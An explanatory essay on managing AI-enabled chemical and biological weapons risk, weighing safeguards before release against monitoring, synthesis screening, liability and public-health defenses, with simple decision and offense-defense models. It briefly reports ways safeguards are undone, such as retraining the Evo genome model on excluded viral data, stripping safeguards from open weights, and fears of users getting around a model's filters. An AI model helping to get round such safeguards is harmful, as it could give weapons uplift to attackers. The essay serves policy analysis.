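# Managing the chemical and biological risks of AI models before or after release

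## What do "before release" and "after release" mean here?

AI models that help researchers design medicines and plan chemical syntheses may also help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Some researchers and officials argue that developers must test models for such abilities against fixed limits before release, because the harm from a weapon may be irreversible. Others argue that limits on models are very burdensome and soon stop working, and that monitoring, checks on materials and stronger public-health defenses do more good.

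A chemical weapon uses a toxic substance to injure or kill. A biological weapon uses a toxin or a pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium. Attacks with either are rare. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with the help of AI. Both camps therefore argue from tests of models, laboratory studies and comparisons with other technologies, and they can draw opposite conclusions from the same limited evidence.

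An *ex ante measure* is one that a developer or government takes before a model's release, such as a test or a refusal to release. An *ex post measure* comes after release, though the line between the two is not always clear.

### Release and harm are different lines

In disputes about accidents, "ex post" usually means after the harm, as when neighbors sue over a factory leak. In disputes about AI models, it more often means after the release. Months or years may pass between release and harm, and much of what a company or government can do falls in that period. For example, a company that notices a suspicious customer and closes the account has acted after release but before any harm. The objection that ex post measures come too late may therefore apply to lawsuits but not to account closures.

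*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of events from the development of an AI ability to the harm it causes. A developer builds the ability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Release is part of the second step, well before the first harm. The main measures fall into three groups along this chain.

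*Before release*, a developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and test what it can do. The developer can compare the test results with a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argues that early assessment would ideally let developers and regulators build in safeguards from the start, or even halt the training or release of a model.

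*After release but before harm*, the developer can watch how people use the model, block answers, close accounts, fix faults and withdraw the model. Other people can act too. For example, makers of synthetic DNA and RNA can check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is, which is called *synthesis screening*.

*After harm*, doctors, public-health agencies and courts do most of the work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists contact tracing, quarantine and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics among the measures for withstanding an attack and recovering from it. Liability and criminal penalties also belong to this stage. A stockpile can shorten an outbreak and a court can order compensation, but neither can reverse deaths, and the argument from irreversible harm is strongest at this stage.

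Several measures belong to both groups. Engineers build and test a filter on answers before release, but the filter runs afterwards, each time a user types a question. In a gradual release, what a developer learns from the first hundred users comes after release for them and before release for everyone else. Health agencies buy a stockpile years ahead of an attack and open it only once people fall ill. Courts impose penalties after the harm, though Bernardi and colleagues point out that the main value of penalties is to deter people beforehand.

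Synthesis screening fits the scheme least well because it is not a measure on the model. It works the same whether a customer got the idea for an order from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts measures by where they apply. Some change the model itself, some are part of the service through which people use it, and some, like synthesis screening, operate in wider society. Where a measure applies is a separate question from when it applies. Screening has no fixed relation to any model's release, but it comes before harm, and those who doubt the value of limits on models usually count it among the measures they favour.

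So the dispute is narrower than its labels suggest. A company that plans to rely on monitoring must have it ready on the day of release. Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on models to weaken as training gets cheaper, but they still call for adaptation to complement those limits, not replace them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, also wants both. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a test result should be able to stop a release, and how to divide spending between models and everything around them.

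### Four terms, and some bread

Knowledge or technology is *dual-use* when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A lesson in picking locks helps both a locksmith and a burglar. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that a system that improves chemical synthesis may support the making of both medicines and toxic substances. The paper concludes that controls should target dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than restrict whole fields of science. That advice is sensible but hard to follow when a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker make a request in the same words.

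*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose 100 novices try to bake a sourdough loaf with only a search engine, and 20 succeed. Another 100 also have a chatbot, and 30 succeed. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The choice between these figures matters because a rise from 1 success in 100 to 4 in 100 is a fourfold improvement, even though 96 people still fail.

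Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical weapons acquisition. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The results of such trials depend on the comparison group. Researchers who want to watch people work in a laboratory face legal and treaty limits, so they often substitute harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria, as Bengio and colleagues explain.

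*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and information already allow. If ten chatbots already explain sourdough well, an eleventh adds almost nothing. It may still give a novice real uplift over a search engine, so a study that uses the internet as its baseline can find large uplift from a model whose marginal risk is close to zero. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate even when each looks acceptable. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 percent over the one before, the total risk would rise by about 63 percent.

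*Tacit knowledge* is practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, much as an experienced baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) applies the term to whatever scientific protocols usually leave out, from the quirks of a particular set-up to motor memory. Much of the risk depends on whether a model can supply this knowledge, because a beginner with excellent instructions may still fail in the laboratory without it. A chatbot that can look at a failed experiment and tell a beginner what went wrong offers help that a search engine never did.

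### Chatbots and design tools

A *general-purpose model*, such as a chatbot or an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps and uses other software), handles many kinds of tasks in ordinary language. A *biological design tool* is a model trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. Sandbrink separated the two because they seemed likely to help different people. A chatbot makes existing knowledge easier to reach, which matters most to people who know little, while a design tool may let experts do things they could not do before. A few rich companies build the leading chatbots, while many academic groups build design tools and publish them openly.

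A writer for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, ran a harmless search in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures. The writer looked up a protein remembered from old textbooks and got results full of codes and confidence scores. Claude could explain the terms, but doing anything useful with the answer would have taken far more expertise.

That gap is closing, because agents can now operate specialized tools on a user's behalf. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that Claude has designed new proteins on its own and that laboratory tests confirmed they bind as intended. Writers also disagree about which models are general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3 and the DNA-trained model Evo 2, because scientists can adapt them to many tasks. Most writers on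 biosecurity class such models as biological tools, so readers may need to check which models a claim about "general-purpose AI" covers.

### How a model reaches its users

Release is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models published with their data and code. For chemical and biological risk, four forms of release matter most.

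| Form of release | What the developer can still do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Log all use, retrain the model, delete it | Theft, leaks and misuse by staff |
| Vetted users | Check identity and purpose, log use, end access, repair or withdraw the model | False credentials; insiders at approved institutions |
| Public service | Filter answers, close accounts, repair or withdraw the model | Misuse that looks like ordinary science |
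| Open weights | Publish a corrected version, ask hosting sites to remove copies | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |

Synthesis screening, disease surveillance, stockpiles and criminal law remain available in all four cases.

*Managed access*, which some companies call trusted access, means giving sensitive abilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the company would reserve it for organizations that do legitimate research to improve human health and keep strong security controls. In September the company opened it to eligible organizations worldwide, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).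 A separate tier covers its ordinary models, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to describe their organization and intended uses. The need for such programs is evidence that safeguards can hinder beneficial research, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

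When a model is offered as a public service, safety depends more on filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a model open to the general public that passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, Opus 5. The company admitted that, as a result, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. It again responded with managed access, announcing in *Made with Fable 5.1* a program, developed with the US government, for the advanced biology abilities of a sister model, Mythos 5.1.

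A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it after release. Fable's first public release raised fears that users would get around its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, recounts that the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company shut off the model worldwide. Public access later returned. SecureBio rightly presents this as a warning against improvised decisions, but it also shows that a company can reverse the release of a hosted model, which can prevent further harm but can't undo harm already done.

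*Open weights* are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer can't change or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded, and users can remove safeguards far more easily than they can from a hosted model. Weights can also become public without the developer's consent, and vetting users offers little protection against this if they receive the weights themselves. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

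### How the question arose

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues gave an early warning by showing that a drug-discovery model could propose tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. The following year, in a classroom exercise at MIT, students without scientific training used chatbots for an hour and got candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. The exercise had no control group and didn't test anyone's laboratory skills, but it shaped the debate that followed. In June 2023 Sandbrink wrote that mandatory evaluations before release could be critical for language models, and later that year a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI lowered the barriers to chemical and biological weapons.

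The first controlled studies found that AI models gave little or no significant uplift over the internet, which encouraged sceptics. In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky still judged that even the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks of this kind. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) set out a way to prepare without slowing development unnecessarily. A developer commits in advance to particular safeguards, but must put them in place only if a model shows a particular ability.

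The conditions began to apply within a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) records that in May 2025 Anthropic declared, provisionally and as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower chemical and biological threshold. Later in 2025, OpenAI activated safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early-warning alert. Anthropic's tests had not found definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and OpenAI also said it lacked "definitive evidence" about its models. Neither company could rule out that its model would give a novice serious help, but both released their models with the extra safeguards in place.

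## Why set limits before release?

The case for setting limits before release combines four claims: some releases can't be reversed, a single failure may be too large to learn from, defenses take longer to build than a model takes to spread, and the threat of lawsuits deters developers too little. Writers often treat these as one claim, but any one could be false while the others are true, and they don't all support the same kind of limit.

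Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argue in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that developers should test models for dangerous biological abilities before deployment, when they can still add safeguards or restrict access. They draw on decades of debate about risky laboratory research. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, starts instead from the people who might carry out an attack. He had warned about AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons for years before the essay (Fortune, 2026). Both works hold that measures taken after release are not enough alone, though neither opposes them.

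### A simple rule for release

A simple rule, offered here only as an illustration, makes it easier to see where the disagreement lies. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model now rather than later. Let p be the chance that the release leads to a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, H the harm from that catastrophe, and r the share of the harm that later measures can still avert. The developer should release now if

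B > p × H × (1 − r)

Suppose H is $1tn and p is 1 in 1,000. Without any later measures, the expected loss is $1bn. If later measures can avert 95 percent of the harm, the expected loss falls to $50m. If they can avert only 10 percent, it is $900m, or 18 times as much. The benefits of a release worth $200m would exceed the expected loss at 95 percent but not at 10 percent, even though the model and the attacker are the same.

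Two people can therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about releasing it. Someone who trusts monitoring, vaccines and emergency response will set r close to 1, while someone who thinks that a release is irreversible, or that defenses will arrive late, will set it close to 0. Liability also matters, because a developer that makes this calculation for itself may count only its own losses.

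The rule is crude because it measures lives and money in the same unit and works only if someone can estimate p. It also counts only marginal risk, so p may be close to zero even for a dangerous model if people can already download an equally capable one.

### Irreversible releases

Developers cannot recall model weights that others have copied. Similarly, Pannu and colleagues argue that once a dangerous design produced by a model is public, it becomes a blueprint for any group or country outside the reach of synthesis-screening rules. They therefore call screening critical but insufficient.

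The best example from Pannu and colleagues is the genome model Evo. Its academic developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Within a few weeks, other scientists had trained the published model further on data from such viruses. Pannu and colleagues conclude that the precaution did little to reduce real risk.

This example supports setting some limits before release, but not all of them. The decision that mattered was whether to publish the weights. Leaving out the data was also a limit set before release, and it failed because the weights were public. Testing the original model might have missed the problem too, unless the testers had retrained it as a later user could.

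Another argument for setting limits before release is that it keeps the developer's options open. A developer that holds weights back in March can still publish them in September, but it can't undo a release. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, otherwise a critic of precautionary rules, accepted a version of this argument in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, that its release brings $200m in benefits either way, and that a dangerous model causes an expected loss of $5bn. Releasing it at once has an expected value of minus $300m. A three-month test that costs $20m and reliably reveals whether the model is dangerous raises the expected value to about $160m. If the test can't reveal this, the delay has no benefit, because the value of waiting depends on what the developer learns in the meantime.

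The argument that release is irreversible is weaker for hosted models, because a developer can shut them off, as Anthropic did with Fable. This difference alone justifies a stricter limit on open-weight models than on hosted models with the same abilities.

### Too large to learn from

Societies make most technologies safer by trial and error. After a plane crash, investigators study what happened and manufacturers change the part that failed. This works because one crash kills a limited number of people and everyone else can apply the lesson. Pannu and colleagues are concerned with different harms, such as new human pandemics or comparable outbreaks among animals or crops. They write that once these begin, there may be "limited opportunity to stop them". They would therefore rather prevent the creation of agents that could cause such harms than try to control the harm afterwards.

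Amodei thinks such an attack has not yet happened because mass killing takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to cause a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. As exceptions, he cites Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent mail bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefense researcher who appears to have been behind the anthrax letters. Amodei fears that an AI model could give the ability to people who have the motive but lack the skill or discipline, by guiding them through a long process and helping when something goes wrong.

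As more people become able to carry out a biological attack, an attempt becomes more likely, even if the share who would try stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten million of those able tries each year. If 30,000 people in the world are able, the chance of at least one attempt in a given year is about 0.3 percent. If 30 million are able, it is about 95 percent. An attempt may fail, but a very rare motive could still become dangerous because, in Amodei's words, it "only has to materialize once". Amodei's claim is stronger than this example, because he expects the people who gain the ability to be more likely to want to kill than those who already have it.

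Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that bad actors may not use the ability even if they have it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent individuals. It may also take months of patient work, which most disturbed people would not finish. Amodei finds some comfort in this, and thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen immediately after one becomes widely possible. However, he thinks it unwise to rely on attackers' preferences, which can change, and he notes that organized terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been very patient.

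That reply is reasonable about motive, but the argument is weaker on ability. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic was measuring its own products, and even a tripled chance may be small. The first failure also may not be enormous. An unskilled attacker with a chatbot might well bungle the attack, and investigators would learn something from the failed attempt. The claim that one failure may be too large to learn from is about the worst outcomes, so it supports special treatment only for abilities that could lead to them.

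### Slow defenses

Amodei wants more spending on early detection, air disinfection, protective equipment and rapid vaccines, but he has limited hopes for them. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders must detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, and deliver that to very large numbers of people. Unless they move extremely fast, much of the damage happens before they finish. Amodei therefore regards preventive safeguards as the main defense for now, though he allows that new technology could shift the balance. In the rule above, this means he thinks r is low today but might rise.

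Models also spread, and the time between the first model with an ability and the wide availability of that ability is called the *adaptation buffer*. A limit before release can lengthen this buffer, as long as rivals don't release something equivalent in the meantime. Suppose that a country needs three years to build up protective equipment, but a dangerous ability would otherwise become widely available in one year. A six-month hold by every leading developer would help, but people would still face the ability without that protection for 18 months instead of 24.

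Defenses are slow to build, which is as good a reason to start building them now as it is to limit models in the meantime. Sceptics of limits can accept nearly everything Amodei writes about slow vaccines and still conclude that governments should have ordered more protective equipment years ago. A temporary limit also does little good if nobody uses the time to build defenses. The argument best supports combining a temporary limit with a plan for what defenders will finish before it ends.

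Amodei similarly regards synthesis screening as a complement to safeguards on models. He supports requiring it by law, but he wrote in January 2026 that the United States had no such federal requirement. If screening and other defenses became much better, the case for limits on models would weaken. A developer that set a threshold when r was 0.10 should be willing to reconsider it if r reaches 0.95.

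### Why lawsuits may deter too little

An alternative to setting limits before release is to let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm that results. This liability can make companies careful without requiring them to get permission in advance. A company that expects to pay for every injury it causes will keep spending on safety until another dollar of spending would prevent less than a dollar of harm.

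The standard answer comes from the economics of accidents. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about accidents in general, so applying the argument to AI models extends it.

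The most obvious problem is that a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costs $1bn and cuts the chance of a $1tn harm by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $10bn to society. But a firm with $10bn in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by only $0.1bn. If the firm considers only its own money, it won't take the precaution, and the risk of harm beyond its assets will fall on other people.

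Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the general form. Society wants a firm to choose the level of spending on care, x, that minimizes

x + p(x) × h

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and h is the harm. A firm that faces only liability will instead minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance of a lawsuit if harm occurs, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is whichever of the two amounts is smaller. The two sums match only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm could pay for all the harm. In the example above, where q is 1, the firm would need assets of more than $100bn before the precaution was worth buying. If the chance of a lawsuit were one half, it would need more than $200bn.

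The problem is therefore worst among small developers and university groups. A very large technology company could have enough to lose that it would take this precaution, but even the largest would give too little weight to a harm many times greater than its assets.

A developer may also escape a lawsuit. Investigators may take years to identify an attacker, and a model that ran on the attacker's own computer may leave the developer no record of what it was asked. Even with a record, the developer can argue that a criminal chose to do the killing. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that courts can in principle make up for missed cases by raising damages, for example by doubling them if injurers pay only half the time. But higher damages do not further deter a firm that could not pay the original amount.

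Knowledge is divided more evenly between developers and governments. Developers know their own models better than officials do, which favors liability, because it leaves decisions about care to them. Governments may know more about who is trying to obtain weapons. Shavell's 1983 model covers the case where firms and the regulator each have information the other lacks. If firms underestimate the part of the risk that only the regulator knows about, liability leads them to take even less care, and a required standard can correct this.

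Liability costs less to run than testing before release, because courts get involved only after harm, while every model has to be tested, including those that turn out to be harmless. This advantage is limited because lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

For catastrophic misuse, the limits on what firms can pay and the chance that they won't be sued seem to matter most, and Shavell concludes that the state should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. In his 1983 model, though, combining regulation with liability is generally best, because the required standard can then be lower and liability still gives riskier firms a reason to exceed it. Regulation alone does just as well only when firms have so little to lose that liability wouldn't make them take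 more care.

In the same model, a regulator that can't tell firms apart must set one standard for all of them, which requires too much care from low-risk firms and too little from high-risk ones. A capability threshold partly addresses this problem by imposing duties only on the AI models that reach it, but it works only as well as the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

A possible alternative to both is a tax on expected harm. Shavell notes that such a tax, like regulation, doesn't depend on a firm's ability to pay for the harm itself. In the example, however, each percentage point of risk would cost the firm $10bn, which is everything it owns, and officials would still have to estimate the risk to set the tax.

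Competition adds to the pressure on developers. Amodei says the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect and block weapons-related answers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. A rival can save that money by not using them, and he thinks no company can solve this problem alone. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that made its competitors pay the same cost, but that doesn't affect whether his reasoning is sound.

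### Precaution also costs lives

The most serious objection to these arguments is that waiting can also kill people. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle, under which governments should act against any possible serious harm without proof, gives no guidance because every option carries risks. A regulator that keeps a medicine off the market for further tests protects patients from its side effects, but others die because they can't get it. Those deaths are irreversible too, so if irreversibility is a reason for caution, it is also a reason against delay.

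Suppose a model would speed up the arrival of a treatment that saves 12,000 lives a year. Holding the model back for three months delays the treatment by three months, so 3,000 people die whom it would have saved. Suppose the hold also gives the developer time to remove the risk of an attack that would kill 10 million people despite every measure taken after release. On average, the hold then prevents more deaths than it causes only if the chance of that attack is above 3 in 10,000.

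Advocates of limits can reply that a hold on general release need not stop medical research. If vetted scientists could continue nine-tenths of the work under managed access, the hold would lead to 300 deaths instead of 3,000, and the break-even chance would fall to 3 in 100,000. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much research continues under such restrictions, which is an empirical question. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge the tradeoff, warning that testing models for every possible contribution to a biological accident or crime would sacrifice too much knowledge and preparedness for public-health emergencies.

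Another objection is that nobody knows p. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, support setting thresholds in advance, but they concede that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range of plausible values instead of a clear threshold. If estimates of p range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the break-even figure of 3 in 10,000 falls between them, and a developer can't use the calculation to decide what to do.

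They advise building in margins of safety and accepting thresholds that are good but imperfect. This is sensible engineering practice, but with so wide a range, the size of the margin is largely a judgment about how much benefit to delay for how much safety. A capability threshold avoids the need to estimate p because it depends on what the model can do, which testers can at least try to measure. But it ignores much of what determines p, including whether anyone wants to attack and whether they can get the materials, so capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge.

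Uncertainty about the probability of harm doesn't favor release, because a developer that releases a model on those grounds is in effect assuming that the probability is low. Still, critics of limits can fairly object when advocates describe a mere possibility of harm and leave everyone else to prove that it is negligible.

### Where should precaution stop?

If a rule considers only the worst possible outcome and treats its harm, H, as infinite, any chance above zero forbids release. Such a rule would ban search engines as well as chatbots. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that the same reasoning also works against the precaution. One can always imagine the precaution leading to catastrophe. For example, a delayed model might have designed a vaccine that would have stopped a natural pandemic, so the rule would forbid the delay too.

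Defenders of precaution have replied by narrowing the principle. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. The threats must also be realistic, which rules out most of the stories Manson had in mind. Sunstein himself came to accept a limited principle for catastrophic risks that nobody can assign probabilities to, as long as governments still consider cost.

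Engineered pandemics plausibly meet the conditions about unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition that the possible gains be unimportant is much harder to meet, because AI in medicine could save lives. Gardiner's argument is therefore strongest for limits that sacrifice little, such as withholding one ability that hardly any medical researcher needs, and is a poor reason to hold back a whole model.

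Pannu and colleagues propose something similar. They want developers to focus narrowly on abilities that could make it easier to cause a pandemic or a similarly widespread outbreak. They would test whether a model can, for example, help make a pathogen spread more easily, rather than check it against a list of known pathogens, because lists miss new threats and can give false reassurance. They want developers to set each threshold before testing and tie it to a particular action, such as removing dangerous information or restricting access. A clear negative result would also be valuable because it would show which models need no special treatment. When they surveyed 12 leading developers in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published thresholds of this kind.

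Amodei's proposals for government are more gradual. He would begin with laws that require developers to disclose what they test and find, then add stronger rules as the evidence becomes clearer. He makes a partial exception for biological weapons, where he thinks the time for targeted legislation "may be approaching soon". He also warns that badly designed rules can waste effort on tests that don't improve safety and provoke a backlash against better rules.

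Limits meant for a narrow set of risks may expand to cover others. Raman and colleagues published a first draft in November 2024 that covered malicious use of dangerous capabilities. By February 2025 they had expanded its scope beyond capability-based risks, and their list included discrimination, toxicity and socioeconomic disruption along with chemical and biological weapons. The added risks may be serious, but they mostly build up over time, and a government can observe them and change course, so the argument from irreversible catastrophe gives little support for a release limit on them. Sunstein's criticism would apply to a threshold that treated every harm of AI as being as urgent as a pandemic.

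Even the narrow version leaves a threshold to set. Pannu and colleagues ask whether a model would meaningfully increase the number of people able to cause a pandemic, and they admit that "meaningfully" is hard to quantify. Their focus on harms that spread would also leave most help with chemical weapons outside the gravest category. A nerve agent can kill everyone in a train carriage, but its victims don't pass it on to people in the next city as they would a virus. Company thresholds, however, usually put chemical and biological weapons together.

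## Does biology favor the attacker?

Amodei's point about slow vaccines is part of a broader claim, common among biosecurity researchers, that biology favors the attacker. If they are right, r in the rule above (the share of harm that measures taken after release can still avert) will tend to be low. But successful biological attacks are very rare, which would be surprising if they were cheap and easy. The two sides of this dispute often have different attackers in mind.

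### The balance as a ratio

The *offense-defense balance* is the ratio of the cost of a successful attack to the cost of preventing or withstanding it. If a burglar needs $300 of tools to break into a shop, and a $100 lock would stop the burglary, the ratio is 3:1 and favors the shopkeeper. If only a $900 alarm would stop it, the ratio is 1:3 and favors the burglar. The ratio doesn't determine who wins, because a rich shopkeeper can buy the alarm anyway.

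Garfinkel and Dafoe showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the ratio can also change as both sides spend more. They model a conflict with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. To find the balance, they pick a level of success and compare D with the smallest A that reaches it. The result usually depends on D, so the balance is not a fixed property of a technology.

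One of their models concerns software. A program has N hidden flaws, each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the two sides search independently, the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose a program has ten flaws and an attacker needs to find one that the defender has missed. If the defender puts in 1 unit of effort, the attacker needs about 1.1, which slightly favors defense. If the defender puts in 5, the attacker needs only 2, and the ratio of 2:5 favors attack. If the defender puts in 9, the attacker needs 10, and if the defender puts in 10, the attacker cannot succeed because the defender has found every flaw. As the defender's effort increases, the ratio therefore shifts toward the attacker at first and later toward the defender.

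Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one. They list four conditions that together produce it: full coverage of a weak point stops an attack there, enough spending covers every weak point, the attacker can find a gap when spending is lower, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall.

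Missile defense probably doesn't meet these conditions. If nine in ten interceptors hit their targets, one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and ten get through when each side fires 100. More spending by both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can fill every path to the target with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible.

They left attacks with pathogens to future work, so applying their model to biology is guesswork. An attacker can clearly find gaps. Whether a defender could ever close them all depends on what counts as a weak point. If each pathogen is a weak point that needs its own vaccine, the list is very long and an attacker may be able to add to it. If the weak points are routes of infection, such as shared indoor air, the list is short and one measure can work against many pathogens. Spending on general protection could therefore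 eventually favor the defender, even if spending on one vaccine after another never does. Either kind of protection would still have to work well, because a vaccine that protects only some people is more like an interceptor that sometimes misses.

### Five asymmetries

In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, compared attackers and defenders in five respects and concluded that four favor the attacker. Turner, in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), and Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, summarize the argument and agree with its conclusion. The five comparisons rest on very different kinds of evidence.

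**Speed of spread** is the best-supported argument, because the world recently saw it with COVID-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental mRNA vaccine about nine weeks later. Britain began vaccinating the public in December, after countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths. This was a record for a new vaccine, but the virus still spread much faster than the vaccine could reach people. However, the argument applies only to agents that spread from person to person. Anthrax normally doesn't, so the number of victims stays roughly fixed while doctors treat people who have been exposed.

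The **cost** comparison rests on rough estimates. Turner writes that making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and staff cost billions every year. At $300,000 against $3bn, the ratio is 1:10,000. But this compares one attempt at an attack with a defense against every attempt, and the balance is supposed to measure the cost of a successful attack. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, each success would cost $300m and the ratio would be 1:10. The same vaccines and staff also protect people from natural outbreaks, so only part of their cost should count as biodefense. The estimates make it likely that attack is cheaper, but they give little indication of how much cheaper.

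One argument that biology favors the attacker is the **breadth of threats**. Scientists know of more than 1,500 pathogens that infect humans. An attacker needs only one, while the defender has to prepare for all of them and for engineered variants. The count is well established, but it overstates the problem because most of these pathogens don't spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic.

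The argument that **tolerance of failure** favors the attacker rests on logic. An attacker whose experiment fails can try again, while defenders have to stop every pandemic. Moulange adds that attackers can keep trying only until someone catches or deters them. Each attempt also leaves purchases, messages and possibly sick people for investigators to find.

Defenders also have more room for error than this argument suggests, because an epidemic can die out even if many infections get through. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Vaccination cuts transmission by 40 percent, cleaner air by another 40 percent and masks by 20 percent. None of these is close to perfect, but together they bring the number down to

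3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.864

Each round of infections is then smaller than the last, and an outbreak that starts with 100 people ends after about 735 cases in total. Without the measures, the tenth round alone would bring almost 6 million new cases. Several mediocre layers of defense can therefore succeed, as long as they are in place early.

**Access to tools and knowledge** is the one comparison that favors defenders. Governments, universities and drug companies have far more money than any terrorist, and they can mostly work in the open, hire specialists and ask colleagues for help. Turner expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

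Defenders can also lose the advantage of having more money than the attacker if governments spend it on something else. According to Think Global Health, a health policy website, the World Health Organization faces a $2.5bn shortfall after the United States, which once supplied a fifth of its resources, withdrew its funding. The agency has cut staff and delayed disease surveillance, even as 124 countries approved an agreement on sharing data and money in a pandemic.

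Open science also helps attackers, who can read what defenders publish. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports concern about universities' open biological tools and data, which lack the access limits that companies already place on their own data. One proposal is to build large new datasets for curing diseases but reserve the most easily misused ones for legitimate scientists. This would protect part of the defenders' lead in knowledge but could slow the research that created it.

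The five factors matter at different times, so a count of four to one doesn't settle which side biology favors. Access to skill and materials matters before an attack, when the attacker still has to produce something that works. Speed matters once a contagious agent is spreading, and an attacker who never produces a working agent can't benefit from it.

### Attacks and programs so far

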